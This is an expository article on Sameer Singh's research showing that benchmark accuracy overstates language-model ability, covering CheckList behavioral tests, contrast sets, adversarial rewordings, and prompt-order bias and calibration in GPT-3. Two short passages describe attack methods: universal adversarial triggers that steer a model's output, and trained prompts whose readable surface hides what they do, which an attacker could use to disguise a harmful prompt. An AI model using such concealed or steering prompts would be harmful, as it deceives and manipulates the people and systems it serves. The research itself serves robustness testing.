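# Sameer Singh on evaluating language models beyond accuracy

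## Why Singh says test accuracy overstates ability

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine, who works on the robustness and interpretability of programs that process language. According to his faculty page, UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh*, he earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2014 and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Envive, an AI company for online retailers. UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025) describes the company under its original name, Spiffy.

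Since the late 2010s, Singh has argued that the standard score for language models, the share of examples set aside for testing that they answer correctly, overstates their ability.

### How researchers score a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Developers call this first stage pretraining. Until about 2020, they usually followed it with fine-tuning, which is further training on labeled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Users of later, larger models can often skip fine-tuning and write a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples and then a new case, without changing the model. Singh first made his argument about fine-tuned models and older kinds of classifier, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

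To measure what a model has learned, researchers divide their labeled examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare their models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the scores.

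The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a typical benchmark. Each example pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question, and the model must pick out the words in the passage that answer it. The main score, F1, measures how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that by 2020 the best models scored more than 40 points above the baseline released with the dataset in 2016.

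### The claim and the reasons for it

In the abstract of a May 2019 talk at Stanford, *Discovering Bugs in NLP Models Using Natural Perturbations*, Singh (2019) wrote that it is hard to decide when a model is good enough because held-out accuracy metrics "significantly overestimate real-world performance". In July 2020 he said that models increasingly beat humans on particular datasets, although "these models are not as good as humans for many of these tasks" (UC Irvine, *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020*, 2020). The same article quotes a tweet in which he said that models are not as good as they seem on leaderboards, but that there was no structured way to test them.

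The Stanford abstract is about the gap between a test score and performance on whatever users send after release. The 2020 remark is about a different gap, between a score and mastery of the task, which could exist even if users sent exactly the kind of input that the test set contains.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Singh wrote with three colleagues, presents CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. Its introduction gives three reasons to be cautious about test accuracy: test sets are often not comprehensive, they contain the same biases as the training data, and a single average makes it hard to see where a model fails and how to fix it. The first two problems can push a score too high, while an average hides failures even when the score is accurate.

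Cases missing from a test set can be hard to notice. In one standard collection of film-review sentences, 18 percent of the validation examples contain a negation. BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models from Google and Facebook, classified 91.5 and 93.9 percent of those examples correctly, yet both failed simple negation tests that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for CheckList. Presumably many of the review sentences had enough other clues for a model to classify them correctly without handling the negation.

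Training and test sets share biases because people who write examples have habits, and researchers usually take both sets from one collection. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. In both the training and test sets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. A model can learn that pattern and score better on the test without understanding how the two sentences relate.

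*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that successive small edits to logic questions barely changed most models' average accuracy, even though the models changed their answers to individual questions. An average stays level when gains and losses cancel out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, was more consistent than the smaller open models but still changed answers on a hard dataset.

### The husky and the wolf

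The best-known example of a shared bias comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled 60 other photographs "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color or pose. They made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would spot the flaw.

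They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method the paper introduced. LIME hides random patches of a picture, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the classifier for pictures close to the original. The patches with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

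Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, and because every student answered the same questions twice, some of the shift may come from taking a second look. According to UC Irvine's *Husky or wolf?*, Singh used the example in a talk to argue that researchers without insight into a model are easy to mislead.

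In the same 2016 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also showed that real datasets can have such flaws, not just invented ones. They used 20 Newsgroups, a well-known collection of online forum posts, to train a classifier to sort posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94.0 percent held-out accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. The word occurs in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those are about atheism. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,638 web pages, half on each subject, and it got 57.3 percent right, not much better than chance.

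### Contrast sets

In 2020, a team of 26 researchers led by Matt Gardner and including Singh ran a more systematic test by editing the test sets of ten existing datasets by hand. Specialists in each dataset, in most cases the people who had made it, changed test examples slightly, usually so that the right answer changed too. For example, a model might have to decide whether a sentence is true of a picture. If the sentence correctly describes two dogs facing each other, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Nearly everything else stays the same, including any accidental clues, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

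For a test example x with right answer y, Gardner and colleagues formally define a contrast set C(x) as a sample of pairs (x′, y′) where the distance d(x, x′) is below some small ε and typically y′ ≠ y. A model is consistent on the set only if it gives the right answer y′ for every x′ in it. In practice, the specialists judged what counted as a small edit instead of measuring a distance. They worked without seeing any model's outputs so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

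The team then tested a model at or near the state of the art on each dataset. Scores fell on all ten, by as little as 4.6 points on judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and by as much as 25.7 points on DROP, a reading and arithmetic test that Singh had helped create.

The edited questions might simply be harder. To check, team members who had not written the examples answered questions from four of the datasets.

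| Dataset and task | Model: original → edited | People: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref, who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so harder questions may account for part of the model's drop there. On the other three datasets, people lost 3 points or less. The team did not run this check on the remaining six.

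Consistency ranged from 78.8 percent down to 8.0 percent. These figures look worse than they are, because one error fails a whole set, so even a model with no particular weakness will score lower on consistency than on accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but if the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A grammatical parser that scored 95.7 percent on a standard benchmark attached the phrase correctly in both versions of a sentence only 17.3 percent of the time, which is still a striking gap. It usually attached the phrase to the same word in both versions, a bias that the benchmark score did not reveal.

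Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote. The results also don't show how often users would send such inputs, so they support Singh's 2020 remark about mastery of the task more directly than his 2019 claim about real-world performance.

### Whether the rankings survive

The best objection to Singh's argument is that someone using a leaderboard to choose between two models needs only their order to be right, not their scores. The main evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order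 of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, new accuracy closely followed a straight line, at about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test tended to score about 1.1 points higher on the new one.

That pattern also helps explain the fall in accuracy. If years of tuning had fitted models to the quirks of the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less than older ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest new ImageNet pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize even to that small change. The CheckList paper reasonably cites this study as evidence that held-out scores can overestimate performance, but the same data show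 that those scores rank models very well.

Miller and colleagues found much the same for language, using more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. Scores barely changed on new questions about Wikipedia passages, so held-out accuracy did not overstate performance on new material of the same kind. When the passages came from other sources, average F1 fell by 3.8 points for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews, while people lost at most 3.0 points. Singh's claim therefore holds up where the text differs from the test material. The leaderboard also largely holds up, because the relationship between old and new scores was nearly linear in every case.

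In the CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call performance on held-out data "a useful indicator" and object only to treating it as sufficient.

But a new test set gathered in the old way will contain the old biases, as Gardner and colleagues point out, so if models keep the same order on both sets, that may only mean that the same shortcuts work on both. In the 20 Newsgroups experiment, the order reversed when the shortcuts stopped working. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a second classifier on data with many of the misleading words removed. It scored 88.6 percent on the held-out posts, against 94.0 for the first classifier, but 69.0 percent on the new web pages, against 57.3. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. This is a single pair, and the researchers knew about the flaw in advance, so the result shows that the order can reverse but not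 how often it does.

Studies of more recent language models suggest that how well test results carry over depends on how far the new use is from the test. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and ran 34 models on them. Scores declined and the ranking stayed fairly stable, but the models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and a ranking of models that far apart is hard to change. *Position* (2025) reports that natural rewordings can distort rankings among seven models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, a much narrower field.

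Model rankings change more when the task changes than when a benchmark is revised. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of each, and eight other tasks that should require the same commonsense. Rankings stayed largely the same on three of the four revised benchmarks. On the other tasks, models moved by six places on average, and the benchmarks were consistently good predictors for only two of the eight: following a character's false beliefs and judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. Some of the tasks were tiny, one with just 31 examples, so chance must explain some of the movement. But *BenchBrowser* (2026) also found rankings that held for some uses and reversed for others, even when the test questions were on the right topic. A leaderboard rank is a reasonable guide to performance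 on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, but a much weaker guide to performance on other tasks.

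## Adversarial probes and behavioral tests

In the Stanford talk where he criticized held-out accuracy, Singh also presented ways to find the errors it misses. He and his colleagues had been building adversarial probes, which are inputs changed on purpose to test whether a model fails where it should not. The best-known probes of image classifiers add noise that people cannot see and that rarely arises outside a deliberate attack. Singh was looking instead for bugs that "can occur naturally when a model is deployed".

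### Rewordings and contradictions

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for small rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning but change a model's answer. Their program paraphrases a sentence by translating it into other languages and back, then keeps the paraphrases that change the answer. It turns these into search-and-replace rules, favoring rules that preserve meaning, change many answers and do not duplicate each other. People then reject any rule that changes the meaning.

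One question-answering model gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km. When the question ended in two question marks instead of one, the model answered "more than 1,050,000". Adding the extra question mark turned 3 percent of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, and shortening "What is" to "What's" flipped 2 percent. Most individual editing rules like these flipped between 1 and 4 percent of correct answers, but four rules together flipped more than 10 percent for a model that answers questions about pictures.

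People are not good at finding such rules. The researchers asked 26 students, graduates and professors with training in the field to write some, and their rules flipped about 3 percent of correct answers on each of two tasks. The program's rules flipped 14.2 and 10.9 percent, counting only rules that the same people accepted as harmless rewordings. On the picture task, they accepted fewer than 9 of every 20 of the program's rules. Retraining on reworded examples cut the error rate on such rewordings from 12.6 percent to 1.4 percent on the picture task and 3.4 percent on film reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy.

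The other probe checks whether a model's answers agree with one another. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, in *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), describe a model that correctly counted one bird in a picture, then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?" and "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" Their program takes a question and answer about a picture or passage and uses grammar rules to write a new question whose answer follows from the original answer. To check these implications, the researchers showed workers the original question and answer without the picture. The workers could answer 99 percent of the new questions, and 97 percent of those answers were right.

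None of the seven models in the study had an average consistency above 75 percent. The three picture models did worst on questions like the one about two birds, scoring 22.4 to 35.3 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers suspected that the data was the cause, because 12.3 percent of its answers but only 0.3 percent of its questions contain a number.

Training the picture models on the program's questions raised their consistency on new questions from the same program to about 94 percent or more, but their consistency on implied questions written by people rose by only 2.6 to 5.6 points. The models had mostly learned the kinds of question the program generates, so a high score on a test that developers have trained for is weak evidence that a model has the ability being tested.

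Singh also worked on universal triggers, strings of words that push a model toward a particular output across many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used them partly to diagnose models. They confirmed that models for judging whether one sentence follows from another rely on biases in their dataset.

### How CheckList works

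Each of these probes tests for one kind of failure. In 2020 Singh said that companies' own testing was "quite heuristic and ad-hoc" (UC Irvine). CheckList was an attempt to make testing systematic. It adapts behavioral testing from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs against stated expectations, one ability at a time. Because testers don't need to look inside the program, the method also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

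Testers fill in a matrix with abilities as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten abilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, resistance to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, much like the unit tests programmers write for a single piece of code. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "That cabin crew is extraordinary" as positive.

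An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction, such as replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a tweet to an airline. The researchers counted a failure if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the model's output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model rate its sentiment as more positive. The model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 after the addition.

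Minimum functionality tests need someone to supply the right answers, or labels. The other two types compare two outputs of the same model, so testers can run them on any real text without labeling it. But a model can pass these tests even when both outputs are wrong. For example, a model that called every tweet positive would pass every invariance test.

Testers write templates to produce many examples quickly. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." If the first slot can hold "didn't" or "can't say I", the second "love" or "like", and the third "food", "flight" or "service", software can generate all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". A sentiment model should label all twelve negative. A model that labels nine of them positive or neutral has a failure rate of 9/12, or 75 percent. With longer word lists, Google's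 commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4 percent of the sentences from this template.

### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on film reviews. BERT scored 92.7 percent on the film-review benchmark and RoBERTa scored 94.8 percent. The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the tests.

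| Test, with an example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Simple negation: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
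| Question and answer: "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Invariance: a different place name in a real tweet | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Neutral sentences: "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

BERT and RoBERTa were only 2.1 points apart on the benchmark, but on sentences with the negation at the end, BERT failed 84.8 percent of the time and RoBERTa 7.2 percent. The two research models did better than the commercial ones on almost every test that did not depend on recognizing neutral sentences. That surprised the researchers, because the companies advertised their models for social media, while BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on film reviews.

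The same thing happened on a second task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT scored 91.1 percent on that benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3, both above human accuracy. BERT failed 98.0 percent of pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", and RoBERTa failed 34.4 percent. But RoBERTa did worse than BERT when one question asked whether somebody is an advisor and the other whether they used to be one, failing 96.8 percent of those pairs while BERT failed 61.8 percent.

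On SQuAD, a larger version of BERT with an F1 of 93.2 failed every case of a test that put a negation in the question. Given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor, it answered Mark. The model also showed a gender bias. When the text had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1 percent of the time. With the names reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2 percent of the time.

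### The user studies

To find out whether CheckList would help people who already test carefully, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the sentiment model in the table. That team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and had fixed bugs that customers reported. The researchers explained the method without showing the tests they had written. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some tested for things the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect negation like "I wish it was good".

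The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one session with no comparison group. The researchers also helped write the code for the tests, and Ribeiro himself worked at Microsoft.

The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with at least a graduate course in language processing, or the equivalent, had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the abilities, and six received the descriptions and the template tools. They wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated how serious each failure was on a five-point scale.

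The unaided testers found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with the descriptions of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Templates increased the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the gain in bugs came with the descriptions. The groups were small, though the difference between working with and without the descriptions is large. Another person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

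### Objections

A company can't infer from a 90 percent failure rate on invented sentences how often its customers will run into the failure. For example, BERT failed most of the invented sentences with a negation at the end but got most of the real review sentences containing a negation right, so the weakness rarely mattered on the film-review benchmark.

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that CheckList should complement benchmarks, not replace them, and that invariance and directional tests can use real text. Failure rates on the invariance tests with real tweets ranged from 2.4 to 24.8 percent, far below the worst results on invented sentences. These tweets were still edited for the tests, and because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, averaging their results would not measure a model's overall ability. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) accepts that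 no test set can cover everything users type and recommends test data that follow the distribution of real inputs. With such data, a team could estimate how often users encounter failures, but it would still need targeted tests for rare, serious ones.

Some of the neutral tests are unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, because both were trained on reviews labeled only positive or negative, with no neutral examples. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. They acknowledge that the failure rates of 94.6 and 81.8 percent on neutral sentences mostly reflect this mismatch between the training data and the tests, and they leave such tests out when they compare the research models with the commercial ones. The test with the negation at the end does not have this problem, because it accepts either "positive" or "neutral".

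In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates that other researchers had used to measure bias, without changing their essential content. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". After a small group of experts reviewed the new versions, the team measured bias in RoBERTa with both the original and reworded templates.

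For sentiment, 13 of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion about gender bias. In nine cases a significant bias in favor of men disappeared, and in one it turned into a bias in favor of women. The results were even less stable when the model had to fill in a blank. With "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 21.7 percent of positive traits more with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised that to 66.5 percent, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.1 percent.

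This matters for CheckList because a template filled with hundreds of word combinations is still a single sentence pattern. The original paper reports that BERT always rated sentences of the form "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" as negative when the first slot held "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive for "Asian" or "straight". That result rests on one template, and the model had no neutral label to learn from. The 2022 study did not retest it, but different wording might well have changed the result. Seshadri and colleagues recommend handwritten fairness datasets where suitable ones exist, and otherwise a larger and more varied set of templates. Ribeiro and colleagues had also warned that a model that passes such simple tests is not necessarily fair.

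### From fine-tuned models to agents

Old failure rates can also mislead people about new models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, counts CheckList among the more careful ways of evaluating models but complains that researchers cite the failures of old systems as if they were current. None of ten randomly sampled papers analyzing pretrained models at a 2021 conference covered a model released after summer 2019. CheckList's own 2020 results, which come from models now several generations old, show how quickly such findings can become outdated. RoBERTa almost never failed a test that the older BERT failed most of the time.

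The method has stayed relevant longer than the scores. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions of it for hate-speech detectors, clinical models and 12 types of language, and notes that designing templates is laborious. Some later tools use language models for part of that work.

Much of the later research builds on tests that need no labels. Software engineers call them metamorphic tests, and they were the model for CheckList's invariance and directional tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules for such tests from 44 papers. Each rule specifies how outputs should be related when inputs are related in a given way. They used 36 of the rules to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2.

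The average failure rate was 18 percent. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60 percent were real faults. If that share held for all the failures, the true rate would be nearer 11 percent. A false alarm can occur when, for example, an automatic edit changes the meaning of the text. *LLMORPH* (2026), on the software behind the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from zero to 70 percent, depending on the rule and the task. The model versions tested were already old when the results came out, so these results too are a poor guide to current models.

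After a failed test, developers also have to work out what to fix. In ordinary software, the failure can usually be traced to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), by the same team, points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Singh discussed the causes of such failures, along with CheckList, on the TWIML AI Podcast in September 2020. Developers can retrain a model on the failed cases, but the experiment with implied questions shows that the effect can be narrow.

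Testing has since moved on to agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and scored 1,140 runs. In the conditions where an agent chose nearly the same sequence of tools each time, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, against 61.2 percent in the others. Like an invariance test, this check needs no right answers, but it repeats an input instead of changing it. Consistency correlated modestly with correctness, at 0.32, so it is better used as a warning sign than as a substitute for checking the work. The final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the agent's actions were identical, so testers have to compare actions instead of text.

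*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models against the safety claims their developers publish about them. It matches each claim to prompts that should bring out the promised behavior, then varies the prompts to look for a counterexample. This avoids some arguments about what a model ought to do, but it only works for claims that prompts can test.

The failures researchers describe have also changed. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) tested three models on long office-style tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tended to finish a plausible piece of work before checking exact identifiers and firm requirements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote polished documents but sometimes overlooked security limits or the sources of its information, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often broke the required format. A template that tests whether models misread short sentences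 like "The food is not poor" would be unlikely to catch these mistakes.

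## How the argument changed after GPT-3: the prompt

The models that Singh and his colleagues tested with CheckList each performed one task, so a test score measured the model alone. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can sort film reviews or pick out the airline in a travel request, depending on the prompt. Changing the prompt can change the score, so a test now measures the model and the prompt together.

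### Predicting text and learning a task

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, a talk at New York University, Singh (2022) granted that few-shot prompts had produced exceptional results, which improved with larger models and datasets. But he argued that the goals behind training such models are "not precisely the same as what we need from few-shot learners". Developers train a language model to produce likely continuations of text, while someone who writes a few-shot prompt wants the right answer to a new case, even if that answer is an unlikely word.

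Singh gave the talk *Lipstick on a Pig* again at Oregon State University in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In the new abstract, he still wrote that the two objectives "are not perfectly aligned", and added that making the "pigs" presentable may take "a more comprehensive approach than currently anticipated". In both versions, he also argues that models reason better about numbers common in their pretraining data.

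In the undated abstract of another talk, *How Language Models Work (and That's Why They Don't)*, Singh makes the stronger claim that "this very paradigm of language modeling also introduces fundamental limitations". If so, better prompts alone will not remove them. The abstract does not name the limitations, so the claim is hard to test.

*MISGENDERED*, a 2023 paper from Singh's research group, UCI NLP, gives an example of a failure that prompting only partly fixed. Hossain, Dev and Singh told models which pronoun a person uses and asked them to complete a sentence with it. For newly coined pronouns such as "xe", the models were right 7.6 percent of the time. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy, but it leveled off at 45.4 percent. The researchers partly attributed the failure to how rarely such pronouns appear in training data.

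### How much the examples and their order matter

The main evidence for Singh's argument about prompts comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), on which Singh was the last of five authors. They treated a few-shot prompt as three separate choices: the format, the examples, and their order.

In one experiment, they gave GPT-3 four film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and asked it to classify new ones. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 possible orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, barely above chance, to 93.4 percent, close to the best results of the time. In a prompt with two examples, accuracy was 88.5 percent when the negative example came first and 51.3 percent when it came second.

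More examples did not reliably help. Results still varied widely with 16 examples, and on a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0 to 25.9 percent when the researchers went from no examples to one.

The film-review figures come from the smallest GPT-3 in the study, which had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest, with 175 billion, was much steadier on the same task. Across different sets of four examples, its accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 for the smallest. But the largest model's standard deviation was 19.4 points when it had to judge whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

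### Why the answers shifted

Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases. One was that GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent answers in the prompt. On a test of factual knowledge with four examples in the prompt, 50.2 percent of its answers repeated one from the examples, although only 24.7 percent of the correct answers did.

It also favored answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, it labeled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative.

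Finally, GPT-3 was biased toward words that are common in its pretraining data. On the task with 14 topics, which were equally frequent in the test, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 predicted a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label is on the web.

These tendencies fit Singh's thesis well. Words that are common or have just appeared are good guesses about how a text continues, but poor evidence of whether a film review is positive.

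The biases can also make a model look worse than it is. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability for good and bad reviews alike, so the usual cutoff of 50 percent produced many errors. With a cutoff of 68 percent, it would have classified 94 percent of the reviews correctly. Its probabilities did distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but the prompt had shifted them toward "positive". In 2019, Singh complained that test scores overestimate performance. After GPT-3, a low score could be misleading too, and Zhao and colleagues warn that studies using prompts to find out what models know may underestimate their knowledge.

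### Correcting the bias

Their remedy is to measure the bias and divide it out. They keep the prompt as it is but replace the new case with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. Any difference is an estimate of the bias that this particular prompt creates. For an input x and a label y, the corrected score is

score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | N/A)

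and the label with the highest score wins.

Suppose that for the input "N/A", the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative". For a real review, it assigns 0.6 to "positive" and 0.4 to "negative", so the uncorrected answer is "positive". The corrected scores are 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, the correction moves the cutoff for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

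The researchers averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs: "N/A", a blank, and a placeholder for a missing word. The table gives the largest GPT-3's average accuracy, in percent, over five random sets of four prompt examples, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| Types of question | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
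| Whether a passage supports a claim | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| Fourteen topics | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |
| Film reviews | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| Factual knowledge | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

The correction needs no labeled data, and on news topics it did almost as well as the best correction of the same type that the researchers could find using labeled data. It did not improve results on factual knowledge in this setting, and it works only where testers can see the model's probabilities. For answers longer than one word, the correction adjusts only the first word or word fragment. Zhao and colleagues say it reduces but does not remove the need to search for a good prompt.

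### Prompts that nobody can read

A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Developers can train such lists directly and use them in place of words, leaving the model unchanged. These continuous prompts often work well, but people can't read them. An obvious way to interpret one is to replace each list with the word whose own list is closest.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading that can be. Singh was one of the 11 authors. They trained prompts for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to do two things at once: solve a classification task and stay close to a text that had nothing to do with it. Formally, they minimized

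task error + γ × distance from the chosen text

with γ, the weight on closeness, usually set to 0.01. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences.

On film reviews, the prompts' closest words matched the chosen text with an overlap score of 98 out of 100, yet average accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 percent. On four of the five datasets, the overlap was at least 94 and the prompts lost no more than 2 percent of the accuracy of prompts trained without the restriction. On the fifth, a dataset of question types, the overlap was 86 and the loss was 2.3 percent. A prompt that correctly classifies reviews could therefore read as an instruction to flip their sentiment. This mismatch between what a prompt appears to say and what it does was easier to produce in larger models.

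The researchers searched for misleading prompts, so they showed that such prompts exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The result also provides little evidence about prompts that people type. It does mean that developers can't learn what a trained prompt does by reading the words closest to it. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a harmful prompt behind harmless text.

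### Is prompt sensitivity smaller now?

Unlike GPT-3, most later models are specifically trained to follow instructions, and the effect of example order on average scores now looks much smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, mostly open ones of up to 27 billion parameters, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt. Reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and choosing different examples produced 2.3. As in 2021, order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples, but both effects were modest. For OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, reordering produced a standard deviation of 2.3 points, close to the average.

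Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can be steadier still. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three kinds of instruction: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert role, and an order to reply with a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. Scores that close to perfect have little room to vary, but two small models that scored around 60 percent also showed no significant difference. The study used no solved examples, so it didn't test the choices that caused the most trouble with GPT-3.

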